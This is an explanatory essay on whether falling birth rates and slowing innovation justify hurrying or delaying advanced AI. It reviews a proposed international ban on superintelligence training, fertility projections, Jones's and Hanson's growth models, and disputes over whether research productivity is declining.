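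The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Governments would have to put all but the smallest clusters of AI chips under international monitoring. An international agency could allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. As a last resort, member countries could use military force to destroy the hardware of anyone trying to build superintelligence, even in countries outside the treaty.

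The treaty would last indefinitely. Its members would review it every three years, and a majority of the agency's executive council could change the technical limits. But every member would have to agree to change its basic purpose, so a single country could keep the ban in place. A country could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and other countries could still attack it if it started building superintelligence. These clauses would make the ban hard to reverse, so people who fear permanent stagnation have reason to worry about them.

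Yudkowsky and Soares do not want humanity to go without superintelligence forever, though. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they call "now or never" a false dichotomy and say the real choice is between rushing and taking the time to do the job properly. They believe researchers could in principle learn to make superintelligence safe, but are nowhere near doing so today. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they suggest that people with enhanced intelligence might manage it, given years or decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also presents its proposed restrictions as temporary.

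Such a plan still needs a working scientific economy. Enhancing human intelligence would take decades of difficult biological research, and a shrinking, stagnant world might be unable to pay for it or unwilling to allow it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have a reason to want growth to continue during the ban.

### Speeding up everything else

Someone can want both faster growth and slower AI development. A government can make it easier to build houses and power stations, approve medicines more quickly and fund more research, while limiting the training of the most powerful AI systems. Philosophers call this differential technological development, which means speeding up useful and protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones.

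Yudkowsky and Soares are close to this position. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they describe themselves as "ardent fans" of most technology who think superintelligence is uniquely dangerous. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they argue that if human brainpower were already producing very rapid progress in science and medicine, there would be much less reason to rush to build superhuman AI.

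This middle view avoids much of the conflict, but it requires the other sources of growth to be strong enough. If Hanson is right that innovation will stop as population falls, cheaper housing and better research funding might only postpone the problem. It also requires governments to be able to separate AI from other technology. Faster progress in general gives AI companies more money, more electricity and better chips, so it may speed up AI unless there are firm limits on training. Limits that are too broad, however, could block AI tools that would help biologists or engineers without posing any great danger.

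People who agree about stagnation can still disagree about whether to hurry AI. Suppose two people think a world without advanced AI faces a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, and that successful AI would end this danger. The first thinks building AI now carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, which twenty years of safety research would reduce to 4%. Waiting would slightly lower humanity's chance of survival, from 95% to 94%, so she wants to go ahead. The second thinks the same research would reduce the risk from 30% to 15%. By his estimates, waiting would raise the chance of survival from 70% to 83%, so he wants to wait. Better statistics on birth rates or productivity would not settle their disagreement, because it is about how dangerous AI is and how much safety research would help.

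The two sides differ on these questions:

1. How far will fertility fall, and could it recover?
2. How much would a shrinking population reduce innovation?
3. Is research really becoming less productive?
4. Are businesses and institutions becoming less able to adapt?
5. Does stagnation make a catastrophe more likely?
6. Could stagnation be permanent, and could delaying AI make it so?
7. Would advanced AI end it?
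8. Could other remedies end it without general AI?
9. How does the yearly cost of stagnation compare with the safety that a year's delay would buy?

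## How far fertility is falling and whether it could recover

Hanson bases his deadline for human-level AI on the prediction that world population will peak in about thirty years and then keep falling for a very long time. The evidence for an early peak is now fairly good. A decline lasting centuries is much harder to predict, because it depends on how many children people not yet born will have.

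### Birth rates in 2026

The standard source is the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. Analysts expected a new edition in July 2026, but the United Nations still listed this one as its flagship report in September. Its central projection is a world total fertility rate of about 2.23 children per woman in 2026. The rate was above five in the 1960s, according to the Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*, and more than two thirds of people now live in countries where fertility is below replacement.

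Fertility is much higher in Africa than in other regions. PRB's *Beyond the headlines* puts the African rate at 4.1 children per woman, with national rates from 1.2 in Mauritius to 6.0 in Chad. Asia's rate was 1.9 in 2024. United Nations figures for the same year put Latin America at about 1.8, northern America at 1.6 and Europe at 1.4.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) think these figures are already out of date. In *Terra Incognita*, a paper for the *Annual Review of Economics*, the two economists argue that humanity is probably below replacement fertility for the first time in its history. They estimate global fertility in 2026 at 2.19 births per woman at most, according to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, a news summary of the paper. They put global replacement at about 2.2, slightly above the usual 2.1, because more children die young in poor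 countries and some countries have an unusually high share of boys.

The exact year of the crossing is uncertain. Fernández-Villaverde earlier named 2023, in an interview with Thompson in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists three current estimates of the world rate, from 2.2 to 2.29, and cites research that found birth registration only 77% complete across 194 countries. Nobody can detect a difference of a few hundredths of a child with data that incomplete. The fall itself is much larger than the error, since the rate was still 2.6 in 2007, according to *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie.

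Fertility has fallen surprisingly far in middle-income countries. Thailand had a rate of 0.87 children per woman in 2025, Colombia 1.01, Iran 1.35, and Mexico and Brazil about 1.5. Several of these countries now have lower rates than much of Europe. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, points out that the steepest falls are among poorer and less educated women, whom forecasters had expected to keep the average up.

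### One world trend or many national ones

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick investigated whether a single worldwide force is pulling birth rates down. They fitted a single-factor model to fertility rates for 236 countries and territories from 1950 to 2023. This model estimates one movement in fertility that all the countries share and how strongly each country responds to it. Any remaining change in a country's fertility counts as specific to that country.

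The shared part peaked in 1978 and has declined since. But according to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), fertility is now falling because of national trends. These are negative in 219 of the 236 countries, and none is levelling off.

Fertility trends in 219 countries could still share a common cause, because one that reached countries at different times and speeds could look like a set of national trends. Marginal Revolution suggests birth control, which spread slowly and unevenly. The economists' conjecture is "modernity", meaning a society built around formal education, credentials and long careers. Such a society makes a third child expensive and having no children easy. They call this speculative, and they arrive at it partly because housing costs, smartphones and other common explanations don't fit the pattern.

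They also show how little behaviour has to change for fertility to fall. Chip.pl's *Czy ludzkość przestała się rozmnażać?* (2026) reports their example of 100 women, of whom 15 have no children, 10 have one, 60 have two, 10 have three and 5 have four, for an average of 1.8. If the number of childless women rises to 26 and the number with one child to 23, while families of four children disappear, the average falls to 1.3, even though about three quarters of the women have as many children as before.

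### When population will peak

| Projection | Peak year | Peak population | Assumption about fertility |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, medium | 2084 | 10.3 billion | Very low national rates partly recover |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | about 2056 | about 9 billion | Current declines continue |
| United Nations, low | 2053 | 8.95 billion | About half a child fewer per woman than in the medium projection |

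A difference of half a child per woman therefore moves the population peak by thirty years and 1.3 billion people. Most of the disagreement is about what happens to countries with very low fertility. The United Nations expects them to recover somewhat, and projects that South Korea's rate will rise from 0.72 children per woman in 2023 to 1.30 in 2100. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick see little sign of this in recent data. South Korea's rate has risen for two years running, but only to about 0.8.

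They also compared the United Nations' projections with actual birth counts in 37 countries with good registers. These countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. The gap was 36.5% in Colombia, 33.4% in South Africa and 24.1% in Thailand. The comparison leaves out most of Africa, where the largest future increase will come from, because registers there are poor. For China, Wood Mackenzie reports 5.6 births per 1,000 people in 2025, below the United Nations' central projection of 6.2 but above its low projection of 4.7.

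*Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026), which used a neural network to project fertility to 2038, falls between the two sides. It predicts a modest average rise in the 44 populations that had fewer than 1.5 children per woman in 2023, but all 44 stay below that level. The United Nations expects nine of them to rise back above it. Fertility may therefore recover somewhat, but less than the United Nations projects.

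The evidence favours a population peak before 2084. The United Nations has also been moving towards an earlier peak. In 2024 it gave an 80% probability that population would peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

### Why the decline starts slowly and then speeds up

Population keeps growing for decades after fertility falls below replacement, because the large generations born earlier are still having children. Demographers call this population momentum.

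Suppose a country has 3 million people under 30, 2 million aged 30 to 60, and 1 million aged 60 to 90, and everyone dies at 90. Fertility suddenly drops to 1.5 children per woman and stays there. The 3 million young people will have about 2.1 million children, because 1.5 is roughly 71% of the replacement rate of 2.1. Thirty years later the country has 7.1 million people, up from 6 million, even though fertility is well below replacement. After sixty years it has 6.7 million, and after ninety years 4.8 million.

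Momentum can also prolong a population decline. If fertility returned to replacement after those ninety years, the population would still shrink, because so few young people would be left to have children. It would level off at about 3.3 million without regaining its earlier size.

Once momentum has run out, the rate of decline depends on the ratio of fertility to replacement. With generations about 30 years apart, the time it takes for the population to halve is

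30 × ln 2 / ln(2.1 / F) years,

where F is the total fertility rate. At 1.5 this is about 62 years. At 1.8 it is 135 years, and at 1.0, close to Colombia's present rate, only 28.

The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, of the University of Texas at Austin, have looked furthest ahead. In *Long-term population projections* (2024), they and two colleagues projected what would happen if fertility stayed below replacement after 2100. The world's population passed two billion in the 1920s, and in their projection it falls back below that mark roughly four hundred years later. About four fifths of all the people who will ever be born would already have been born. They present this as a scenario and also model recoveries, in which the population settles at a size that depends on when the recovery begins.

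### The record of past recoveries

*The Downside of Fertility* (Goldin, 2025) finds few increases in birth rates in recent history, most of which followed the end of a war or an economic slump. The most famous is the baby boom after the Second World War. Romania's birth rate jumped after its dictator banned abortion in 1967, but spikes of this kind rarely lasted.

In *After the Spike* (2025), Spears and Geruso count 26 countries with good records in which women's lifetime fertility has fallen below 1.9 since 1950. None has returned to replacement level. This is the best direct evidence against an automatic recovery, though it covers at most two or three generations, and the countries influence one another, so they are not independent tests.

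Part of today's low fertility rate may be temporary. When women have children later, some births move from this year to later years, so this year's rate understates how many children women will eventually have. If the average age at birth rises by a tenth of a year every year, the measured rate is about 10% too low, and a country measured at 1.5 would have a true rate of about 1.67. For its true rate to be 2.1, the average age would have to rise by more than three months every year, which could not go on for long. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, also find that successive generations of women are ending up with fewer children and more often with none, so delay cannot be the whole explanation.

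Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect only a small rebound from this source. In their concluding remarks, reposted by Sawyer (2026) in *New Paper*, they guess that fertility will stay near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and near 1.5 in northern Europe. They think only very religious societies are likely to sustain 1.8. They add that AI or a change in the make-up of the population could alter these outcomes.

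### Could large families inherit the earth?

The best reason to expect a recovery is selection. People from large families make up more than their share of the next generation. If they tend to have large families themselves, because of their genes, religion or upbringing, average fertility should eventually rise without government action.

After the fall, the 100 women in the example average 1.3 children, but the average child grows up in a family of about 1.9. Studies in rich countries have usually found a fairly weak correlation between the family sizes of parents and children, about 0.1 to 0.2. If a fifth of the difference between those two averages carries over to the next generation, selection raises fertility by about 0.13 children per generation. Getting from 1.3 back to 2.1 would then take six generations, or nearly two centuries, and about twice as long if only a tenth carries over.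 Between 2007 and 2025 the world rate fell at a pace of more than 0.6 per generation, so on these numbers other changes currently outweigh the effect of selection.

Emmanuel Milot and colleagues (2011) found genetic selection for earlier childbearing in the parish records of Île aux Coudres, an island in Quebec. Among women who married there between 1799 and 1940, the average age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22, and the researchers attributed most of the change to genes. The evidence covers about five generations of a small farming community with little birth control, and fertility in Quebec as a whole still collapsed in the 1960s.

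Jason Collins and Lionel Page (2019) replaced the United Nations' assumption that fertility in rich countries settles at a fixed level with one in which children partly inherit their parents' tendency to have children. Their model ran to 2100, about three generations, and projected a larger population than the United Nations did. Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist (2014) simulated a similar process over a longer period and also found that fertility rises. But in their model it can stay low if new ways of life that compete with having children keep appearing fast enough. A trait that leads to large families today may not do so in a world with different careers, entertainments and contraceptives.

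High-fertility religious groups are a faster route to recovery. North America has about 400,000 Amish, and their number doubles roughly every twenty years. They have around six children per woman, and some 85% of those children stay in the community. A group like this grows if the number of children per woman multiplied by the share who stay is above 2.1. For the Amish, the result is about 5. A group with three children per woman would have to keep more than 70% of them to grow. Samuel Arenberg and colleagues (2022), including Geruso and Spears, used this kind of reasoning to show that passing fertility down the generations does not guarantee long-run growth, because high-fertility parents must also have enough children and enough of those children must follow them.

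Other groups have become more like the majority. The Hutterites, a farming sect in Canada and the northern United States, had about ten children per woman in the middle of the twentieth century and roughly half as many by its end, even though they still lived in separate colonies. American Catholics once had noticeably larger families than Protestants, but Charles Westoff and Elise Jones (1979), using surveys from 1955 to 1975, found that the difference had almost vanished within a generation. The Amish have kept having large families for much longer, but they do so by limiting schooling and rejecting much modern technology, so a world they repopulated might not produce many scientists.

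### 2050, 2100 and 2300

Population forecasts for 2050 are fairly reliable because everyone who will be over 24 then is already alive. The United Nations' low and medium projections, about 8.9 and 9.7 billion, differ by less than a tenth. If the low projection is right, population will be at or near its peak in 2050, much as Hanson expects.

By 2100 the range for world population is wider, from 7 billion in the low projection to about 10 billion in the medium one. World fertility will probably still be below replacement, because selection works too slowly to reverse the fall in three generations and no country has shown another way to reverse it. Even the low projection would match the world population of 2011, though people would be much older on average.

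Nobody can predict the population in 2300 with much confidence, so these figures are extrapolations, not forecasts. If the population were 7 billion in 2100, a constant fertility rate of 1.5 children per woman would reduce it to about 0.7 billion two centuries later, while a rate of 2.3 would increase it to nearly 13 billion, ignoring age structure. At their present growth rate, the Amish would number about 5 million in 2100 and more than 5 billion in 2300. A long decline is plausible enough to take seriously, but the evidence doesn't justify treating centuries of falling population as settled.

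## What a shrinking population does to innovation

Most theories of economic growth assume that population is constant or rising. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, examines what they imply if it falls. He finds that living standards would level off while the population shrinks towards zero, which he calls the "Empty Planet" result.

### Jones's ceiling

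Jones starts from an idea production function:

growth rate of A = α N^λ A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, N is the number of people, and α is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many people find twice as many ideas. If it is 0.75, they find only about 1.7 times as many, because some of them discover the same things. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, a world with twice today's technology needs eight times as much effort for the next 1% improvement.

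Now suppose that population shrinks at a constant rate η, so that N = N₀e^(−ηt). Multiply both sides of the equation by A^β:

A^(β−1) dA/dt = α N₀^λ e^(−ληt)

The left side is the rate of change of A^β/β. Add up both sides from today to date t, divide by today's value A₀^β, and write g for today's growth rate of technology, which is αN₀^λA₀^(−β). The result is

(A/A₀)^β = 1 + (βg/(λη)) × (1 − e^(−ληt)).

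As t increases, the last term vanishes and technology approaches its ceiling A*:

A*/A₀ = (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

If λ = 1, β = 3, and technology grows by 1% a year today while population shrinks by 1% a year, the ceiling on technology is the cube root of 4 (about 1.6) times today's level. If population shrinks by only 0.5% a year, the ceiling is the cube root of 7 (about 1.9) times today's level. Income per person has the same ceiling. For a 1% annual population decline, Jones puts long-run income per person 60 to 90% above today's. The 90% figure comes from another plausible pair of values, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.

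If the population shrinks by 1% a year forever, it will do only as much research in total as today's population could do in 100 years, so there is a limit to how high income can rise. This is true even if ideas do not get harder to find, although the limit is then higher, at about 2.7 times today's income.

Half of the remaining improvement arrives within about 49 years if population shrinks by 1% a year, and within about 86 years if it shrinks by 0.5%. (The paper gives half-lives of 85 to 133 years alongside the 1% example, but its formula produces those figures for a 0.5% decline.)

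The same equation shows how much of the slowdown comes from population decline itself. The table gives the level of technology as a multiple of today's, with λ = 1 and β = 3.

| Years from now | Research effort grows 3% a year | Population stable | Population shrinks 0.5% a year | Population shrinks 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.65 | 1.36 | 1.33 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 2.72 | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.43 |
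| 200 | 7.39 | 1.91 | 1.69 | 1.53 |
| Eventually | no limit | no limit | 1.91 | 1.59 |

For the first century, a shrinking population innovates only slightly less than a stable one. Both innovate much less than they would if research effort kept growing. So most of the early slowdown happens because research effort has stopped growing, and would happen even if fertility returned to replacement. The difference between the two populations becomes important later, because only the shrinking one faces a limit on how much it can ever innovate.

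### Acting too late

Jones then lets people in the model choose how many children to have. Parents value having descendants but ignore the chance that a child will have an idea that benefits everybody, so they have fewer children than is best for society. He chooses the model's parameters so that population shrinks by 0.5% a year. A government that counted the value of new ideas would aim for population growth of 1.16% a year, and income per person would then grow by 0.43% a year indefinitely.

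Such a government could, for example, subsidise child-rearing. If it acts while technology is still growing by 1% a year, or even 0.25%, society reaches this path of permanent growth. But if it waits until growth has fallen below about 0.1% a year, even the best policy leads to an empty planet. By then there is so much knowledge for each person that one more person's ideas add very little, so they no longer justify having many extra children. Once population starts to fall under that policy, income per person rises by only another 31%.

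People in the model are "trapped" in the sense that having more children would lower welfare as the model measures it. A generation that wanted a larger population for other reasons could still have one. The result also depends on how people value consumption and descendants. Under one alternative assumption Jones tries, the best policy leads to an empty planet from the start, unless ideas matter much more to the economy than he estimates.

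The point of no return is also a long way off. If technology is growing by 1% a year when population starts to fall, the model takes about 240 years to reach that point, by which time population is down about 70%. Delaying either child subsidies or advanced AI by ten years would use up only a small part of that time.

### Hanson's calculation

Hanson's argument for his AI deadline is shorter. It starts from his rule that innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, which he explains in another Overcoming Bias post, *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*. Innovation gets harder because people make the easiest improvements first, but a richer world with better tools can find more improvements. Growth has been roughly exponential for a long time, so he infers that the two effects nearly cancel out.

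He then imagines an economy that doubles every D years until it peaks, and afterwards halves every H years forever. Everything it produces after the peak adds up to a finite amount. How long would it have taken to produce the same amount if it had kept growing? If output at the peak is 1 per year, the growing economy produces (D/ln 2)(2^(T/D) − 1) in T years, while the shrinking one produces H/ln 2 over all time. The two are equal when

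T = D × log₂(1 + H/D).

Hanson uses a doubling time of 23.9 years, the average since 1980, and a halving time of 60 years, which corresponds to a fertility rate of about 1.5. With these figures, T, the amount of innovation after the peak, is about 43 years' worth. He adds 30 years of normal growth before the peak, for a total of 73. With a halving time of 30 years, the total is 58, and with 120 years it is 92. The innovation after the peak would be spread over centuries, with less arriving in each. As he notes on Overcoming Bias, these are not calendar years.

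His formula turns out to be almost the same as Jones's. In Jones's model with λ = 1, the innovation left after the decline begins, measured in years at the old pace, is

ln(1 + βg/η) / (βg).

Hanson's formula uses the growth rate of the world economy, 2.9% a year, where Jones's uses βg, which is 3% in the example above. With a halving time of 60 years, both give about 43 years. The close match is partly luck, since one number comes from world output and the other from studies of research. But both economists assume much the same thing, that innovative effort has to grow by about 3% a year to keep technology advancing steadily.

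Jones counts only people as effort, while Hanson counts the whole economy, including its machines. If output per person keeps rising for a while after population peaks, the economy will shrink more slowly than the population, and more innovation will be left than the 73 years' worth Hanson estimates. Hanson acknowledges this, but expects output eventually to fall faster than population as businesses lose the advantages of large scale. Counting the whole economy also allows for AI replacing missing workers. Jones's equation does not, and he names AI as one reason his model might fail to predict the future.

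One of Hanson's readers objected that fewer people will still innovate, only more slowly. That is true in both models for as long as anyone is left. But if the amount of innovation each year keeps shrinking by a constant proportion, the total is limited, even over an infinite number of years.

### Countries that grow while they shrink

Japan looks like a counterexample. *The Wealth of Working Nations* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao, 2023) compares the G7 countries and Spain between 1991 and 2019. Japan's working-age population fell by 0.54% a year, but its output per working-age adult rose by 1.39% a year, close to the American rate of 1.65%. From 1998 onwards, output per working-age adult rose by 31.9% in total in Japan and 29.5% in the United States. Japan's output per person rose more slowly, at 0.76% a year, because a growing share of the population had retired.

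This shows that a shrinking workforce can become more productive, but it does not test Jones's theory, because Japan can use ideas from anywhere. Its companies benefited from American software and German machinery while the world's research workforce was growing. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues take technological progress as given in their model. The theory applies to the combined population of all the countries that produce new ideas, which has not yet shrunk. Many of these countries already have very low fertility, however, so the number of possible researchers could peak before world population does, unless India, Africa and other poorer regions do much more of the research.

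A larger study, *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. It followed countries and 722 local labour markets in the United States over seven decades, relating birth rates to incomes decades later, when the children would have reached working age. Countries with one fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 had about 26% higher output per working-age adult in 2020, according to *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026), a summary by NBER, the American research organisation that circulated the study. Total output was no lower, even though there were fewer workers.

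The economists think that employers respond to a shortage of young workers by developing and adopting labour-saving technology. Countries with lower birth rates had more patents for such technology, including automation, exported more high-tech goods, and had faster growth in total factor productivity. If this explanation is right, companies in ageing societies already have a strong reason to develop AI without any government effort to hurry it.

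Other researchers have found that ageing slows growth. Nicole Maestas and colleagues (2023), for instance, estimated that it cut annual growth in American output per person by 0.3 percentage points between 1980 and 2010. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that this result depends on the choice of control variables and on whether the sample includes Alaska, Hawaii and Washington, DC. They also point out that studies showing a negative effect usually cover shorter periods than theirs.

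Even so, comparing countries cannot settle the question that Jones raises. If a smaller world population produced fewer ideas, every country would have fewer to use, so the loss would not show up as a difference between countries. Few of the populations in the study were shrinking, and most were still growing, only more slowly.

One part of the study separates the effect of a population's size from that of its age. Civilian deaths in the Second World War made populations smaller without much changing their age structure, while military deaths mostly removed young adults. Output per worker was later lower in countries with more war deaths overall, but higher in those with more military deaths. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from a scarcity of young workers, not from a smaller population. This is compatible with Jones's view that smaller populations innovate less, although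 war is a poor model for low birth rates because it also destroys factories, cities and governments.

*Is Less Really More?* (Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a smaller world population would slow innovation enough to matter for long-run living standards. A global estimate comes closer to addressing the right question, but it has to rely on a model because nobody has yet observed a modern world with a shrinking population.

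### Where recent growth came from

Even Jones credits population with only a small part of recent American growth. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, breaks down the growth in income per person since the 1950s, about 2% a year, as follows:

- 0.7 percentage points from a rising share of people working in research
- 0.5 points from more education
- 0.3 points from population growth, which increased the number of researchers
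- 0.3 points from putting people in more suitable jobs, largely because discrimination against women and Black Americans declined
- 0.2 points from a larger share of the population having jobs

He calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. To divide the gains from research, he assumes that 1% more researchers eventually lead to about a third of a percent more technology. The labour force grew by about 1% a year, which accounts for the 0.3 points, and he infers that the share of people in research grew by about 2% a year.

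On these figures, a falling population would slow growth without stopping it. If the labour force shrank by 1% a year instead of growing by 1%, growth would fall by about 0.7 percentage points, to around 1.3%. That supports people who doubt that stagnation is near.

But the other sources of growth cannot last forever. Americans gained slightly less than a year of schooling per decade during the twentieth century, but school and college graduation rates have been roughly flat since the 1990s. The shares of the population who work or do research cannot exceed 100%. If schooling and these shares stopped rising and the labour force still grew by 1% a year, long-run growth would be only about a third of a percent a year, according to Jones's model.

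About 1% of Americans work in research, so this share has the most room to grow. If the population shrank by 1% a year, the share would have to rise by 4% a year to keep the number of researchers growing by 3%. At that rate, it would reach 10% of the population in a little under sixty years. A rising share could therefore offset the population decline for decades, provided that the additional researchers are nearly as good as the present ones.

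Better education is a less promising substitute for people. Twenty years of schooling may make someone a much better researcher, but her children start from nothing and need the same twenty years. For better education alone to sustain exponential growth, children whose parents had twice as much knowledge and skill would have to learn twice as much in each hour of school. Jones finds essentially no evidence that they do.

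### What smaller populations managed before

The world of the 1920s had about two billion people, most with little schooling, and it produced penicillin, quantum mechanics and television. A future world of two billion would be far better educated and could build on all of today's knowledge, so it would very likely still produce new inventions.

In Jones's model, progress comes to a complete halt only if population falls indefinitely. A population of any constant size keeps making progress, with no ceiling, though more and more slowly. Suppose that population shrinks by 1% a year until it has halved, which takes about 69 years, and then stays constant. With λ = 1 and β = 3, technology is growing by 0.2% a year when the decline ends. A century later it reaches the level that would have been the ceiling if the decline had continued, and it goes on rising. The evidence on fertility shows that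 nobody can confidently forecast an indefinite decline.

The inventors of the 1920s also had easier problems left to solve. Kenny (2023), in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, contrasts the stirrup, whose inventor needed to know about horses, leather and ironworking, with the Covid-19 vaccine, which required people with doctoral-level knowledge of RNA and much else. He therefore thinks the number of people matters less than it once did and education matters more. He expects progress to slow considerably but not to stop as long as there are people, and he sees "no reason to panic" about ten billion people living well with slowly improving technology.

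Over the long run, progress has been faster when populations were larger. The economist Michael Kremer (1993) traced this link back to prehistory, and Kenny notes that incomes have risen fastest while the world's population has been at its largest. Cause and effect are hard to separate, though, because better farming and medicine also allowed populations to grow. One of Hanson's readers on Overcoming Bias made this point and suggested that innovators with much better institutions could outdo today's even in a world with a tenth as many people.

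Small populations have occasionally lost technology. Kremer cites Tasmania, where the range of technology declined over thousands of years, and nearby Flinders Island, where the whole population died out. He thought such cases probably had limited importance for the world. Jones leaves lost knowledge out of his main model, but warns that if knowledge decayed at a steady rate while population fell, living standards would decline instead of levelling off.

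## Whether research is becoming less productive

The ceiling on technology in Jones's model depends heavily on β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. His value of about 3 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which collected figures on the whole American economy, computer chips, crops, medicine and individual companies. The study found that in almost every area, research effort was rising fast and each unit of effort was achieving less. Critics dispute what the study measures, and some think the problem lies entirely outside research.

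### Growth per researcher

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity with a single division:

research productivity = growth rate of output ÷ effective number of researchers

Output here means whatever the research is supposed to improve, such as the yield of a field of corn. The effective number of researchers, as the OECD explains, is spending on research and development divided by a scientist's wage. A laboratory that spends $30 million a year where scientists earn $100,000 counts as 300 researchers, even if it employs only 150 people and spends the rest on equipment. The measure therefore includes spending on microscopes and computers, but it also includes research money that a company wastes.

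Across the whole American economy, research effort rose about 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while growth in total factor productivity fell by a little under half. Research productivity, which is that growth relative to research effort, therefore fell 41-fold, or about 5% a year. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth from slowing.

The results vary widely by field. Since about 1970, research productivity has fallen about 4-fold for cotton and about 50-fold for corn, on a narrow definition of seed research. For medicine, the economists compared the years of life saved from cancer and heart disease with the amount of research on them. Productivity fell between 1.2-fold and 25-fold, depending on the disease and on how they counted the research. *Big ideas are getting harder to find* (2017), a summary from Stanford University, reports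 that more than 85% of the listed companies in the study showed steady, rapid declines in research productivity, averaging about 10% a year.

Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund (2020) repeated the company-level analysis for China and Germany, using about three decades of data, and found falling research productivity in both. This makes it less likely that the cause is specific to the United States. Because they used the same method, objections to it also apply to their results.

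### Computer chips

The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of about 35% a year. Growth stayed close to that rate from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity, measured as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, therefore fell by a factor of about 18.

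An 18-fold fall in research productivity over 43 years is about 6.7% a year (ln(18)/43). The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the economists' own figure as 6.8%. Chipmakers therefore had to double their research effort roughly every ten years to keep up the pace.

This is less severe than it sounds, because transistor counts were growing so fast. In the idea production function with λ = 1, growth stays constant only if research effort grows β times as fast as the technology. For chips, β is therefore 6.7/35, or about 0.2, so each doubling took only about 14% more researchers than the one before. By this measure, chips are one of the mildest examples of ideas getting harder to find, although they are the most famous. For the whole economy, β is 3, so each doubling of technology takes eight times as many researchers as the one before.

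In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues show how a few adjustments could make even the chip result disappear. Only some of the companies' research concerns semiconductors, and when Bloom and colleagues themselves allow for this, the increase in researchers drops from 18-fold to 8-fold. If half the remaining work is on other uses of semiconductors, such as solar cells and sensors, the increase drops to 4-fold. If the most talented engineers have also moved into software, so that the average chip researcher has a quarter as many ideas, the increase disappears.

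The adjustment for talent matters most and has the least support. It extrapolates from a study of mathematically gifted American children, in which the top 0.25% were about six times as likely to obtain a patent as children slightly lower in the top 1%. The critics themselves think it implausible that the research needed for each doubling stayed constant. Their calculation is a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 18, but not to doubt that the research needed has increased.

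### What counts as an idea

The size of the fall also depends on measuring progress in percentages. By the time of the study, according to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in 1970. Doubling that density adds vastly more transistors than doubling it did in 1970, so it unsurprisingly takes more people. Guzey and colleagues calculate that if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, instead of a fixed percentage, chip researchers became about 64,000 times more productive between 1971 and 2014.

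The economists switched from percentages to years of life saved for medicine, because life expectancy has risen in roughly a straight line. They kept to percentages for crop yields, which have also risen in roughly a straight line. Guzey and colleagues object that choosing units to fit the historical trend makes output look constant almost by definition. Research productivity then has to fall whenever the number of researchers rises, however fast the field is advancing.

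By their own calculations, the productivity of medical research as a whole fell 1.9-fold between 1975 and 2006 if each idea raises life expectancy by a fixed percentage, but rose 1.2-fold if life expectancy grows with the logarithm of the number of ideas. They find the second assumption more reasonable because the risk of death climbs so steeply with age that each extra year should be harder to gain.

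Bloom and colleagues concede part of this in their paper, saying that a more accurate title in some ways would be "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" That is the right question for anyone worried about stagnation, because economic growth is measured as a percentage. If the world added the same absolute amount to its technology every year, its growth rate would keep falling. But we can learn little from the answer about whether scientists are running out of original ideas.

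### The trouble with total factor productivity

The figure for the whole economy depends on total factor productivity being a reasonable measure of technology. In the United States, it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982. Guzey and colleagues point out that during those years the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields grew by 16%, and Americans gained 2.6 years of life expectancy. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, and Britain's was lower in 2019 than in 2003. Neither country lost technological knowledge over those periods, so something other than technology must have lowered the statistic.

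It also misses benefits that people get for free. Encyclopaedia Britannica stopped printing in 2012, largely because readers had moved to Wikipedia. Sales of Britannica counted towards national output, while Wikipedia adds almost nothing beyond the cost of running it. The switch therefore made the economy look slightly smaller, even though it gave more people a much larger encyclopaedia.

These are good reasons not to read much into a single decade or country, but they do not explain a 41-fold fall. If research productivity had stayed constant while effort rose 23-fold, growth would also have risen 23-fold, say from 1% a year to 23%. Even allowing for researchers who duplicate each other's work, with λ at 0.75, growth would have risen about tenfold. Wikipedia and free web searches are valuable, but it is very hard to believe that statisticians are missing that much growth.

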